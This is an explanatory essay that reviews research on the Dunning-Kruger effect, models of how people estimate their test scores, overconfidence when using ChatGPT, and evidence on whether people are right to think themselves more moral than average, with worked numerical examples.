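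The second study took place at a debating tournament where nobody heard any results until six rounds were over. The bottom quarter of debaters thought they had won 59 percent of their debates but had won 22 percent. They overestimated the judges' scores by 2.0 points, or 1.9 after the correction for luck. In further studies, low performers still overestimated themselves even when the researchers rewarded them for accuracy, so they were probably not just claiming more confidence than they felt.

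These studies make it unlikely that bad luck explains most of the overestimation, but they are less helpful on whether low scorers have worse insight than other people. The class overestimated its exam scores by about 3.5 points on average. After the correction, the bottom quarter's error was 3.7 points above that average and the top quarter's was 3.7 points below it. That symmetry comes from the method, which fits a straight line to the data. Krueger and Mueller's account, in which everyone is somewhat too optimistic and has the same poor insight, also predicts a straight line.

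Burson, Larrick and Klayman raised a different objection in 2006, based on people's tendency to rate themselves below average at hard tasks such as juggling. If everyone rates themselves highly on an easy test and low on a hard one, the high scorers will look more accurate on the easy test and the low scorers will look more accurate on the hard one. The researchers found this pattern when they gave people easy and hard trivia quizzes and word games. People's estimates of their rank depended much more on how hard the task was than on how well they had done.

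Ehrlinger and colleagues answered that the 1999 tests had not been easy, since students got only about half to two-thirds of the grammar and card problems right. They also argued that trivia quizzes are unfamiliar, so people have little idea how others will do, and that the original pattern reappears on ordinary tasks such as exams. But Burson and colleagues' experiments still show that a person's level of insight can't be inferred directly from a graph of percentiles. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. A low scorer on a hard test may therefore be too confident about their answers but quite realistic about their rank.

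Percentiles also make the errors look larger. As Scientific American explains, the bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12.5th percentile by definition, even if everyone's scores are close together. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 50 points out of 100, but their score by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percent of the test. People in the bottom quarter also differ in how well they judge themselves. According to Social Science Space, Ed Nuhfer and his team gave students 25 questions on scientific literacy and asked how sure they were of each answer. Of the students in the bottom quarter, 16.5 percent significantly overestimated their scores and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated them. The other 80 percent were fairly close, though this figure depends on how large an error must be to count as significant.

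In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed that researchers look at how self-ratings relate to scores across all scorers, instead of comparing quarters of the score range. If low scorers have especially poor insight, their self-ratings should be more scattered than those of high scorers, and the line relating self-ratings to scores should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for both signs in a sample of ordinary adults and found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had.

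Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A statistical explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, argue that the limits of the scale are enough to produce the effect. A student who usually scores 97 out of 100 can guess far too low but not far too high, and the reverse is true of a student near zero. They used data from 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their marks halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three marks. The model treats each prediction as the true mark plus random error, restricted to between 0 and 100. Magnus and Peresetsky report a nearly perfect fit and conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact.

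The limits of the scale matter less than this suggests. In the simplest version of the model, the random error has a standard deviation of 12.5 marks. A student who gets 10 marks would predict 11.5 on average, because the limit at zero removes some of the low guesses. The limit would hardly affect the prediction of a student who gets 40. To match the data closely across the whole range, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the standard deviation to about 30 marks. The low scorers on the 1999 logic test also got almost half the questions right, so they had plenty of room to guess too low.

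Krajč and Ortmann suggested in 2008 that talent is unevenly spread among students at a university like Cornell, with many bunched at the lower end, and that this could produce the effect. Dunning and his co-workers replied in 2013 that the data from the original studies did not fit the assumptions behind this argument.

### A model of how people guess their scores

By this stage both sides roughly agreed on the shape of the graph but disagreed about the mental processes behind it. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths turned the two explanations into mathematical models and tested which fit the data better.

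In their model, people start the test with a prior belief about their own ability. As they work through the questions, they get a sense of which answers are right and adjust that belief. If this sense is unreliable, a reasonable person will adjust the belief only a little. So among people who expect to do fairly well, those who do terribly will overestimate themselves and those who do brilliantly will underestimate themselves. This resembles regression to the mean, but it comes from people's reasoning and would happen even if the test measured ability perfectly.

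The model takes the chance of a right answer from a standard formula in educational testing. If θ is the person's ability and β is the difficulty of the question, then

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73 percent. The full model also allows for lucky guesses, since each question in the tests had five possible answers. The important addition is an error rate, ε, which is the chance that a person is wrong about whether they got a question right:

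P(thinks it is right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × (1 − P(right)).

Suppose two people take a 20-question test, and each misjudges whether their own answers are right 40 percent of the time. The first gets 5 right. She recognises 3 of them but also mistakes 6 of her 15 wrong answers for right ones, so she thinks she got 9 right. The second gets 15 right. He recognises 9 of them and mistakes 2 of his 5 wrong answers for right ones, so he thinks he got 11 right. She overestimates her score by 4 and he underestimates his by 4, even though they are equally good at judging their own answers.

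The first version of the model assumes the same error rate for everyone. In the second, the error rate falls as the score rises, which is Kruger and Dunning's explanation in mathematical form. The two versions make nearly the same predictions for most people and differ mainly at the extremes, so telling them apart takes a very large sample. Jansen and colleagues recruited almost 4,000 people online for each of two tests, using grammar and logic questions as close as possible to the original ones. They excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed, because a lack of effort could look like a lack of insight.

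| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average guess | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Error rate, if the same for everyone | 40% | 45% |
| Error rate, if it falls with the score | from 45% to 35% | from 50% to 35% |

Jansen and colleagues found that the second version fitted better on both tests. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against complexity. The second version scored better by 29 points on grammar and 49 on logic, and a difference of 10 already counts as very strong evidence. The line relating guesses to scores was also curved, as Gignac and Zajenkowski had said it should be if the effect was real.

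Low scorers seem to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the difference is modest. Even the best scorers had an estimated error rate of 35 percent in these judgments, not far from the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Letting the error rate vary with score reduced the model's total squared error by only 1.0 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic, although much of that error is variation between individuals that neither version of the model could explain. Most of low scorers' overestimation comes from a fairly hopeful prior belief and a poor sense of which answers are right, both of which they share with everyone else.

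The model also has the weakness of treating a person's test score as their ability. With five options per question, someone who guesses every answer will average 4 out of 20. A person who scores 2 is probably as able as one who scores 4 but less lucky, so the two have no reason to estimate their scores differently. This would flatten the line at the low end however much insight people had, so luck may have produced some of the bend that favoured the second version.

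### Are the ablest people the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, reached the opposite conclusion to Kruger and Dunning. They reanalysed data on several thousand people from a large replication of the 1999 experiments and found that people who expected to do well performed better but also overestimated themselves more. They argue that the usual pattern comes from sorting people by their scores. As they explain in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, nobody can foresee their luck on a test, so low scorers look overconfident partly because they were unlucky. Sorting people by the scores they expected avoids this problem.

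We can select people by their test score or by their guess of that score. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that scores average 10 and guesses average 12, both have a standard deviation of 4, and the two correlate at 0.5.

| People with | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| A score of 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| A guess of 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
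| A guess of 16 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

In the same data, low scorers look the most overconfident in the first two rows, and people with high expectations look the most overconfident in the last two. Sorting by guesses is no more neutral than sorting by scores, because the people with very high guesses include those who happened to guess too high. Dawson and de Meza recognise this, and their full analysis treats randomness in scores and guesses equally.

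A simple way to do that is to assume that scores and guesses are equally noisy signs of the same underlying skill. Then whether overestimation changes with skill depends only on how widely each is spread. In the example the spreads are equal, so people at every level would overestimate themselves by 2 points. In Jansen and colleagues' data, guesses varied slightly more than scores, with standard deviations of 3.91 against 3.40 for grammar and 4.05 against 3.59 for logic. On this assumption, people whose grammar skill is one point higher guess 1.15 points higher on average, so the most able overestimate themselves most.

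But a person's guess is a worse sign of their skill than their score on a reasonable test. Self-ratings of ability correlate with performance at only about 0.3 on average, and a reasonable test does much better. If 70 percent of the variation in the example's scores reflects real skill, and we correct only for luck in the scores, each extra point of skill goes with 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 extra points of guess. The least able then overestimate themselves most again, though by less than the uncorrected figures suggest.

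The two analyses differ over what counts as noise. Jansen and colleagues treat the test score as accurate and look for the cause of errors in people's guesses, while Dawson and de Meza allow for chance in both. Treating an error in a guess as chance makes sense if it came from a passing mood, but not if the person always guesses too high, because that is the overconfidence researchers want to measure. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found that people differ reliably in how overconfident they are and that these differences last over long periods, so at least some of the error is not chance. Until researchers test the same people several times and separate lasting misjudgement from momentary error, the claim that the ablest are the most overconfident will rest largely on an assumption.

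Dawson and de Meza also offer a theory of why overconfidence exists, comparing it to the peacock's tail, which is so demanding to grow that only a healthy bird can carry a large one. Great self-belief is less dangerous for an expert than for a beginner, who may attempt something far too hard. Able people can therefore have more of it at the same risk, and others can treat it as a sign of ability even though nearly everyone has too much. The theory fits the results of their reanalysis, but a pattern in test scores is weak evidence about how a trait evolved. The theory is also about what other people can infer from someone's confidence. Confident people can learn little from it about their own ability, since it implies that they are probably overestimating themselves.

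### When an AI system helps with the answers

Kruger and Dunning's explanation assumes that people produce their own answers and need the same skill to check them. That assumption no longer holds when people get help. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the law school entrance exam with the help of ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. The researchers found no Dunning-Kruger effect, as low scorers did not overestimate themselves more than high scorers did. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

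One possible reason is that a fluent explanation makes an answer seem right whether or not the reader could have found it alone. When people use an AI system, their scores depend partly on the system, and how hard a problem felt to them is a weaker sign of whether the answer is correct. The size of the error will also depend on the system. If it gets nearly every problem right, its users can't overestimate their scores by much, though they may still overestimate how well they would do without it.

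### What feeling competent is worth

In all of Kruger and Dunning's studies, people who rated themselves higher tended to do slightly better, so feeling competent is not a sign of incompetence. On the card problems, the top quarter put their test result at the 79th percentile and the bottom quarter put theirs at the 53rd. The estimates were closer on the logic test, at the 68th and 62nd percentiles, so a reader who feels somewhat above average at reasoning shares that feeling with both top and bottom scorers.

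People can judge their own ability better in some areas than in others. Kruger and Dunning expected the least able to overestimate themselves mainly where doing a task well and judging whether it was done well take the same skill, as in grammar and logic. In golf, even a poor player can see that a shot has gone badly wrong. People also rarely overestimate themselves when they have no idea how to begin, so few think they can translate Slovenian proverbs. The risk is greatest when someone knows enough to produce a plausible answer but not enough to see what is wrong with it. Much of what people call good judgement is like this. They often learn little from failing at it, because friends may be too polite to mention the failure and a bad result can always be blamed on bad luck or lack of effort.

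The model from Jansen and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what the feeling is worth. Take an error rate of 40 percent, the figure for grammar when it is the same for everyone. For a person who gets half of such questions right, an answer that feels right has a

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 60 percent

chance of being right. For a person who gets three-quarters of them right, the chance is 82 percent. For a person who gets only a quarter right, it is 33 percent, so most of the answers that feel right to them are wrong. All three people have the same ability to spot errors, and their answers may feel equally convincing to them. To know how far to trust the feeling, they need to know how often they are right on questions of that kind, which they can find out by writing down which answers they are sure of before they look at the key.

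## Are people right to think themselves more moral than average?

Moral superiority, the belief that one is more moral than the average person, is hard to test because people can't check their own honesty or kindness against an answer key, as they can with a grammar test. Psychologists have instead asked whether people's ratings of themselves and of others are consistent, and have compared the ratings with what people do when they have a chance to be generous or fair.

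People very commonly believe that they are more moral than average. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016) reviews evidence that people place themselves further above average for traits such as honesty than for competence, wisdom or intelligence. The gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person may narrow with age for other traits, but it stays large throughout life for moral traits.

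### How much of the gap is defensible

Tappin and McKay recruited 308 people online and analysed the answers of 270. The participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 to 7, and also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality, such as being honest or deceptive, ten concerned agency, which covers competence and drive, and ten concerned sociability. Each set had five desirable and five undesirable traits.

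On average, participants rated their own trustworthiness at 6.10 and the average person's at 4.30, and their own disloyalty at 1.65 and the average person's at 3.06. The pattern was weaker for sociability, and participants rated themselves as less sociable than the average person, at 4.31 against 4.99.

Part of such a gap could be reasonable, as it was for the student who did well on an easy quiz. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so a careful person will rate strangers nearer the middle of the scale.

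Tappin and McKay used social projection to find out how much of the gap this caution could justify. Social projection means using one's own qualities as evidence of what other people are like. It is usually a good idea, because most people are fairly typical. The more similar people's answers about themselves are, the further someone should take it, because one person's answers are then a better guide to everyone else's.

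The researchers measured this likeness by checking how closely each participant's self-ratings followed the average of everyone's self-ratings. The resulting number, the coefficient of similarity, averaged 0.85 for moral traits, 0.73 for agency and 0.52 for sociability. A person who projected as well as possible would then use this rule:

expected rating of the average person = similarity × self-rating + a constant.

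For moral traits the constant was 0.61. Participants rated their own honesty at 5.93 on average, so they should have rated the average person's at 0.85 × 5.93 + 0.61 = 5.65, but they rated it at 4.44. For sociability the constant was 1.77. Participants rated their own cooperativeness at 5.50, which gives an expected rating of 4.63 for the average person, and they gave 4.64. Caution explains the whole gap for cooperativeness but only a small part of the gap for honesty.

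Tappin and McKay then worked backwards from each person's ratings of the average person to the self-ratings they would justify, mainly by dividing the ratings of the average person by the similarity. They summarised each set of ratings by a slope, which measures how much the ratings rise for each extra point of desirability. A slope of 0 describes someone with good and bad traits in equal measure, and a slope near 1 describes someone close to ideal.

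| Traits | Slope for self | Slope for the average person | Self-slope that projection would justify | Indefensible part | People who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Agency | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 50% |

The indefensible part is, apart from rounding, the difference between the self-slope people gave and the one they could justify. For morality, it makes up more than nine-tenths of the gap between self and others. The baseline for the last column is 50 percent rather than zero, because even if people had no bias, about half of them would land on the indefensible side by chance. About half did for sociability. The figures for morality (90 percent) and agency (81 percent) are far above this baseline. Agency is a group of traits that includes being knowledgeable and not being unintelligent.

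The moral result comes from a kind of double standard. Nearly everyone in the sample claimed to be honest, fair and loyal, which is why the similarity was so high. Participants could have inferred that the average person would make the same claims with about as much justification. But they projected their own moral traits onto others no more strongly than their agentic traits, and less strongly than their sociable ones.

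This shows that people's ratings are inconsistent, but not which ones are wrong. The method treats the average self-rating as the truth about the average person. If all 270 participants had exaggerated their virtues, their self-ratings would still have resembled one another, and their low opinion of the average person might have been correct. Tappin and McKay compared ratings only with other ratings and never observed anyone's conduct, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

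They also found that people who indefensibly overrated their agency tended to have higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.30), but that there was almost no such link for moral traits (−0.02). So people's exaggerated sense of moral superiority may have less to do with self-esteem than one would expect. One alternative explanation is that people underrate strangers as a precaution, because trusting a cheat can do more harm than suspecting an honest person.

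### Do people misjudge themselves or others?

To find out which of the two ratings is wrong, researchers need to know what people do. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) investigated whether people feel more generous than their peers because they misjudge themselves or their peers. The Psychologist (2014), a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the method used in this and later studies. Researchers ask people whether they will donate to charity, cooperate in an experiment or vote in a coming election, and how likely their peers are to do the same.

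People consistently say they are much more likely than their peers to do the right thing. But according to The Psychologist, they predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. This suggests that the error is mostly in how people see themselves, and that they see others fairly realistically.

Suppose that 80 of 100 students say they will give to a collection, that they expect about 50 of the others to give, and that 48 students do. At least 32 students were wrong about themselves, although the group's view of a typical student was almost exactly right. Any of them could have made a better forecast by assuming that they would probably act like a typical student.

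Good intentions may explain some of this error. Kruger and Gilovich found in 2004 that people give intentions more weight when they judge whether someone is helpful or considerate than when they judge whether someone is skilful or articulate. People also know their own intentions better than they know other people's. A student who means to give money may count that intention as evidence of generosity, even if they later forget to bring any.

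Forecasts about a single act are a narrow test of whether someone is more moral than average. A person can wrongly predict that they will give to one collection and yet be kinder than most people over a year. Still, the results give a reason to distrust how people expect themselves to behave, especially in situations they have not yet faced.

### Prisoners who rate themselves above the public

Most people may be more law-abiding than the mean, since a few people commit most of the crimes. Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, avoided this problem by studying prisoners, who were unlikely to be above average. The prisoners compared themselves with the average prisoner and the average member of the community on nine qualities, including kindness, morality and honesty.

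The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on every quality, and above the average member of the public on every quality except law-abidingness. Sedikides and colleagues argue that this favours an explanation based on motives, since prisoners are unlikely to have more of these qualities than other people.

The exception suggests that people give themselves less credit for morality, as for intelligence, when clear evidence counts against them. Prisoners can hardly overlook a conviction when they judge how law-abiding they are, but they have no comparable public record of how kind they are.

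It is less certain that the prisoners were wrong about everything else. A prison sentence is evidence about one part of a person's conduct, and it may reflect poverty or a single terrible decision. In *Altruism Behind Bars*, Gummerum and Hanoch (2012) asked 50 male prisoners and 50 other men of similar age to divide money with someone else. The prisoners behaved more altruistically and scored higher on empathy. One small experiment cannot establish that prisoners are more generous than other people, but this one makes it harder to assume that they are less generous. The clearest evidence of error in the prisoner study is that prisoners rated themselves above other prisoners, where a conviction gives nobody an advantage.

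### Trust and fairness with real money

If feeling morally superior reflected a real difference, people who felt it more strongly should behave better. Tappin and McKay tested this in a later paper, *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*. They measured moral superiority with the same method, leaving out the defensible part, and had participants make one anonymous decision about real money.

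In the first study, two strangers each received 20 cents. One, the trustor, could send any part of their money to the other, the trustee. The researchers tripled whatever the trustor sent, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled sum to return. Sending money is a sign of trust, and returning it is a sign of trustworthiness. In the second study, one person received 30 cents and could share any part of it with a stranger who had nothing and could not respond. The researchers treated the amount shared as a measure of fairness.

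Trustors sent about 13 cents on average, and trustees returned 35 percent of what they received. In the second study, people gave away about 10 cents, and half of them split the money equally. The table gives the correlations between these decisions and the participants' ratings. Each row covers about 370 people.

| Decision | Moral superiority | View of own morality | View of the average person's morality |
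|---|---|---|---|
| Sending money (trust) | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Returning money (trustworthiness) | −0.004 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Sharing money (fairness) | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

People who felt more superior were no more trusting, trustworthy or fair than people who felt less so. Tappin and McKay calculated that the results were between about 8 and 15 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. They also found almost no sign that people who thought themselves especially trustworthy returned more money, or that people who thought themselves especially fair shared more.

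The middle column gives slightly more evidence of self-knowledge. People who rated their own morality higher, leaving aside how they rated others, gave a little more in all three cases. With a correlation of 0.15, someone whose moral self-rating is one standard deviation above the mean has about a 56 percent chance of being more trustworthy than average in the game.

This small signal disappears when people compare themselves with others because moral superiority is the gap between how they rate themselves and how they rate other people, which grows when they think better of themselves or worse of others. Those who thought well of themselves gave slightly more, but those who thought badly of others gave slightly less, so the two tendencies cancelled out. Differences in how people saw others accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in moral superiority, and differences in how they saw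 themselves accounted for less than a quarter as much. Most participants thought well of themselves, so those who felt unusually superior usually had an unusually low opinion of others.

That low opinion can sustain itself. Fetchenhauer and Dunning, whose work Tappin and McKay describe, found that people underestimate how trustworthy others are. They suggested that this happens because people who trust someone and get cheated find out, while people who refuse to trust someone never learn whether that person would have kept their word. People may be too suspicious of a stranger who is holding their money and still be realistic about how many of their classmates will give to charity, which could reconcile this result with the finding that people forecast their peers fairly accurately.

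The games have limits. The sums were tiny, although Tappin and McKay cite reviews finding that larger stakes changed behaviour little. Researchers also disagree about whether such games predict conduct outside the laboratory. Keeping the money isn't necessarily selfish, either. In a study by Carlson and Crockett, 47 percent of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus instead of donating it. A poor participant who keeps 30 cents may be more generous in daily life than a well-off one who gives half away.

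### What friends and relatives think

Someone who rates a person they know, in what is called an informant report, can draw on much more than one decision about 30 cents. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues collected self-ratings from 173 students and members of the public, and ratings of the same people from 493 friends, relatives and acquaintances. The questionnaire had 41 statements about fairness, honesty, compassion, self-restraint and morality in general.

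Self-ratings of overall moral character correlated with informants' ratings at 0.36. Two informants who rated the same person agreed less, with a correlation of 0.24. The results barely changed after accounting for the possibility that informants gave higher marks to people they liked. If someone's self-rating was one standard deviation above the mean, there was about a 65 percent chance that a given informant also rated them above the group average.

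Agreement depended greatly on the quality being judged. It was highest for temperance, at 0.42, perhaps because friends can see how much someone eats and drinks. It was 0.20 for honesty and 0.15 for compassion. Agreement between two informants about a person's honesty was only 0.09, barely better than chance. A good liar's friends may not recognise a lie, because they would have to know both the truth and that the liar is hiding it.

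Well-acquainted pairs did better in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, where they rated each other's proneness to guilt and honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. The pairs agreed moderately well, although people also assumed that their partners were like themselves. So people apparently see their own virtues in a friend but not in the average person.

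Helzer and colleagues found that informants rated participants higher than participants rated themselves on nearly every quality. For overall moral character, informants' ratings averaged 4.15 on a five-point scale and self-ratings averaged 4.01. The gap was widest for temperance. This may not mean that people are too modest, because the participants chose their own informants, and people tend to choose informants who think well of them. The analysis also excluded about a third of the original 263 participants because they had too few usable ratings, and a person whom nobody wants to rate may differ from one with several willing friends.

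Praise from friends is therefore weak evidence of being above average. The informants in this study gave an average rating of 4.18 out of 5 for honesty, so a person whose friends rated her at 4 was below the group's average, though she would probably have taken the rating as a compliment.

*What is the moral person like?* (Pringle, Sun and Carlson, 2024) used two samples, totaling 458 people, to separate these impressions into the part that people share with their informants, the part that only the person sees and the part that only the informants see. In the first sample, the shared part explained less than a fifth of the overall impression and the person's own view explained about a quarter, according to *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), an article on the news site PsyPost. Much of the rest came from a general tendency to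 see people positively.

The shared part was small but seemed to reflect something real. In the second sample, participants who considered themselves moral, and whose informants agreed, chose to put more money into a common fund. People whose opinion of themselves was higher than this shared impression attached more importance to a range of moral values. Perhaps they took caring about morality as a sign of being moral. A person who wants to know whether their high opinion of themselves is deserved should give more weight to the part that other people confirm.

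### What a recorder hears

Friends can make the same mistakes about a person as that person does, since they may have heard about most of the person's good deeds from him or her. Recordings avoid this problem. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, had 186 adults carry a small device that recorded for up to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Assistants listened to about 19,000 clips with speech and noted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as thanking, apologising, offering help, criticising and bragging.

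People differed a good deal. They expressed gratitude in 3.2 percent of the clips on average, but one woman did so in 17.5 percent and 16 people never did. They criticised others in 4.6 percent of the clips on average, and one person did so in 22.2 percent. These differences were fairly stable. Among people who carried the recorder on two weekends, four or ten weeks apart, the correlation between the weekends averaged about 0.5 across the behaviours. The moral behaviours were at least as stable as the use of neutral words such as prepositions and articles, which the researchers measured for comparison.

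If people's conduct depended entirely on the situation, nobody could be more moral than average in any lasting way. Some people do seem to be consistently kinder in conversation than others, but the consistency varies greatly between behaviours. In the larger of the two groups, the correlation between weekends was 0.83 for offering help but only 0.05 for gratitude, so the gratitude people expressed one weekend barely predicted what they expressed the next. People may also behave consistently because they keep returning to the same situations. If a patient nurse and an irritable traffic warden exchanged jobs, each might behave as the other had.

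Bollich's doctoral dissertation, *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (2016), used such recordings to check what people say about themselves. In it, 216 students reported how often they behaved in various moral ways, and 982 of their peers reported on the same behaviours. The two sets of reports agreed moderately well, but neither corresponded well with several days of recordings.

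Two people can therefore agree about someone's kindness and both be wrong. But the recordings are also an imperfect standard. A few days of short clips will miss most of what a person does, and audio recordings can't capture silent acts, such as cheating on a test. In the earlier study, the assistants agreed well on what counted as an apology but poorly on what counted as condescension. The list of behaviours is also questionable. The researchers counted pessimism as a negative moral behaviour, with "I doubt this medication will help" as an example, but many of their participants were seriously ill or living with someone who was, so a patient who said this may only have been telling the truth.

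### How a self-rating can be informative and still inflated

People's ratings of their own morality can reflect real differences between them and still be too high. People who rate themselves as more moral get slightly better ratings from their friends and behave slightly more generously in games, yet nearly everyone rates themselves too favourably compared with others. In 2006 Epley and Dunning described self-knowledge as a mixed blessing because it helps to tell people apart but makes this bias worse.

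Suppose 80 percent of people say they are more moral than the median person, and these are the 80 percent with the highest self-ratings. The method used for intelligence also gives the share of them who would be right.

| Correlation between self-rating and conduct | Share of claimants who are above the median | Share of the others who are above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 (returning money in the trust game) | 52% | 42% |
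| 0.36 (agreement with informants) | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0% |

The figure of 0.36 is probably too high, because it measures agreement with friends rather than conduct. Even assuming it is right, claiming to be more moral than average raises the chance of being above the median only from 50 to 55 percent. Declining to make the claim is more informative, because so few people decline that those who do have usually rated themselves well below their peers. Under the same assumption, only 30 percent of them are above the median.

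The calculation also assumes that people who behave better tend to rate themselves at least a little higher. The reverse might be true for some kinds of moral failing.

### Can anyone measure overall moral goodness?

Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, imagine a "moralometer" that could measure how moral someone is compared with other people. They argue that it would be much harder to build than a measure of most other psychological traits, and not only because people give biased answers.

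A measure of morality would need a standard of goodness. Researchers could let each person apply their own by asking "How moral are you?", but two people who gave the same answer might mean different things by it. Researchers could instead set the standard themselves, for example by adding up scores for honesty, compassion and fairness. They would then have to defend their choice against philosophers, who have disagreed about what goodness is for centuries, and against participants who have their own definitions of morality.

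Even if people agreed on which traits are virtues, they would still have to decide how much each one counts. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether a stingy but fair person is more moral than a generous one who plays favourites. The answer can depend on how the virtues are weighted. Suppose Ana scores 80 for honesty and 50 for kindness, and Ben scores 55 and 70. With equal weights, Ana averages 65 and Ben 62.5. If kindness counts twice as much as honesty, Ana averages 60 and Ben 65. Each could sincerely believe that they are the more moral of the two, and no further facts about their conduct would settle the disagreement.

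The same act can also deserve different amounts of credit. A poor person who gives $10 deserves more credit than a rich person who does, and a large donation may be an attempt to gain status. Researchers therefore can't compare people's morality just by counting their acts. They would also need to know people's motives and circumstances, which are hard to observe.

Each available method of measuring morality has different weaknesses. People know more about themselves than anyone else does, but they have reasons to flatter themselves. In one study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, job applicants rated their own fairness 0.86 standard deviations higher than people who answered the same questions only for research. Friends are less defensive but see only part of a person's life. The ideal informant would know the person well without particularly liking them, but such people are rare. Behaviour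 in a laboratory is easy to record but may reveal little about a person's life as a whole, and the most revealing acts, such as saving a life or cheating on a spouse, are either rare or secret.

Sun and Schwitzgebel also raise the possibility of rating inversions, in which better people rate themselves lower than worse people do. A person who understands how sexism works may notice traces of it in her own behaviour, while a more sexist person who has never thought about it sees none in his. People with high standards may judge themselves harshly for falling short, while people who aim only to be about as good as everyone else may feel that they have succeeded. Humility is a virtue in many traditions, and it discourages people from claiming other virtues. The prisoners' ratings make such inversions more plausible, though researchers have not shown how common they are. If they were common,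 feeling morally superior could even be evidence that a person is not. The weak positive correlations in the money games suggest that inversions are not the general rule, at least for sharing and returning money.

Sun and Schwitzgebel take the moderate view that rough moral comparisons are still possible when the difference is large. Stalin was morally worse than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues and faults each had. But people who claim to be better than average are usually comparing themselves with ordinary people who have ordinary faults, and the answer may then depend on how much weight each virtue gets. For many people near the middle, there may be no definite fact about whether they are above or below average.

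Narrower claims are easier to test. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend that researchers measure particular virtues or behaviours in particular settings, and not present the results as a measure of overall goodness. People can narrow their claims about themselves in the same way. There is no agreed test for "I am a better person than most", but someone who believes they give more to charity than most people with their income can compare last year's donations with published figures.

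## If everyone judges by their own moral code, can everyone be right?

Ana and Ben could each claim to be the more moral of the two because they gave different weights to honesty and kindness. Similarly, if people across a whole population live by different moral codes, each may be better than average by their own standard. Most people would then call themselves better than average, and the usual objection that they cannot all be right would not apply, because they would be using different standards.

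### Vague traits leave room for different standards

Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) proposed that people rate themselves most favourably on traits that could describe many kinds of behaviour. "Sensitive" might mean noticing that a friend is upset, choosing words carefully or crying at films, while "punctual" means arriving on time. The researchers found that people claimed a larger advantage over others on ambiguous traits such as sensitivity than on precise ones such as punctuality. Richard Felson had reported a similar difference in 1981 between athletes' ratings of their "football sense" and of their speed.

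*A model of positive self-image in subjective assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) describes how Dunning and his co-workers restricted people's freedom to define a trait. Some participants had to build their definition from a list of six attributes, others from four or two, and a control group had no list. The tighter the restriction, the less people placed themselves above the median. People also rated themselves lower when they had to use someone else's list than when they used their own.

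In three experiments, Logg, Haran and Moore (*Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*) found that a wish to look good inflated people's ratings of themselves, but clearer standards or definitions reduced or removed this inflation. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* gives the example of a father who thinks good drivers are cautious and a grandson who thinks they have quick reactions. Each would call himself the better driver, but if they were judged by who had fewer accidents, they could not both be right.

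"Moral" is at least as vague as "good driver". Tappin and McKay point out that people differ a good deal over which behaviours make someone moral. But vagueness alone does not make people rate themselves highly. A loose definition of juggling doesn't help someone who can't juggle at all. In Justin Kruger's study, students ranked themselves low on hard skills such as juggling, even though people considered those skills more ambiguous than easy ones.

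### Three people with three codes

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena agree that honesty, generosity and loyalty are all virtues, but Ruth cares most about honesty, Omar about generosity and Lena about loyalty. Each gives their favourite virtue 60 percent of the weight and the other two 20 percent each, and has spent years working hardest on their favourite. The table shows their scores out of 100 for each virtue, then their totals under different weights.

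| | Honesty | Generosity | Loyalty | Ruth's code | Omar's code | Lena's code | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 60 | 50 | 76 | 64 | 60 | 66.7 |
| Omar | 55 | 90 | 60 | 63 | 77 | 65 | 68.3 |
| Lena | 50 | 55 | 80 | 57 | 59 | 69 | 61.7 |

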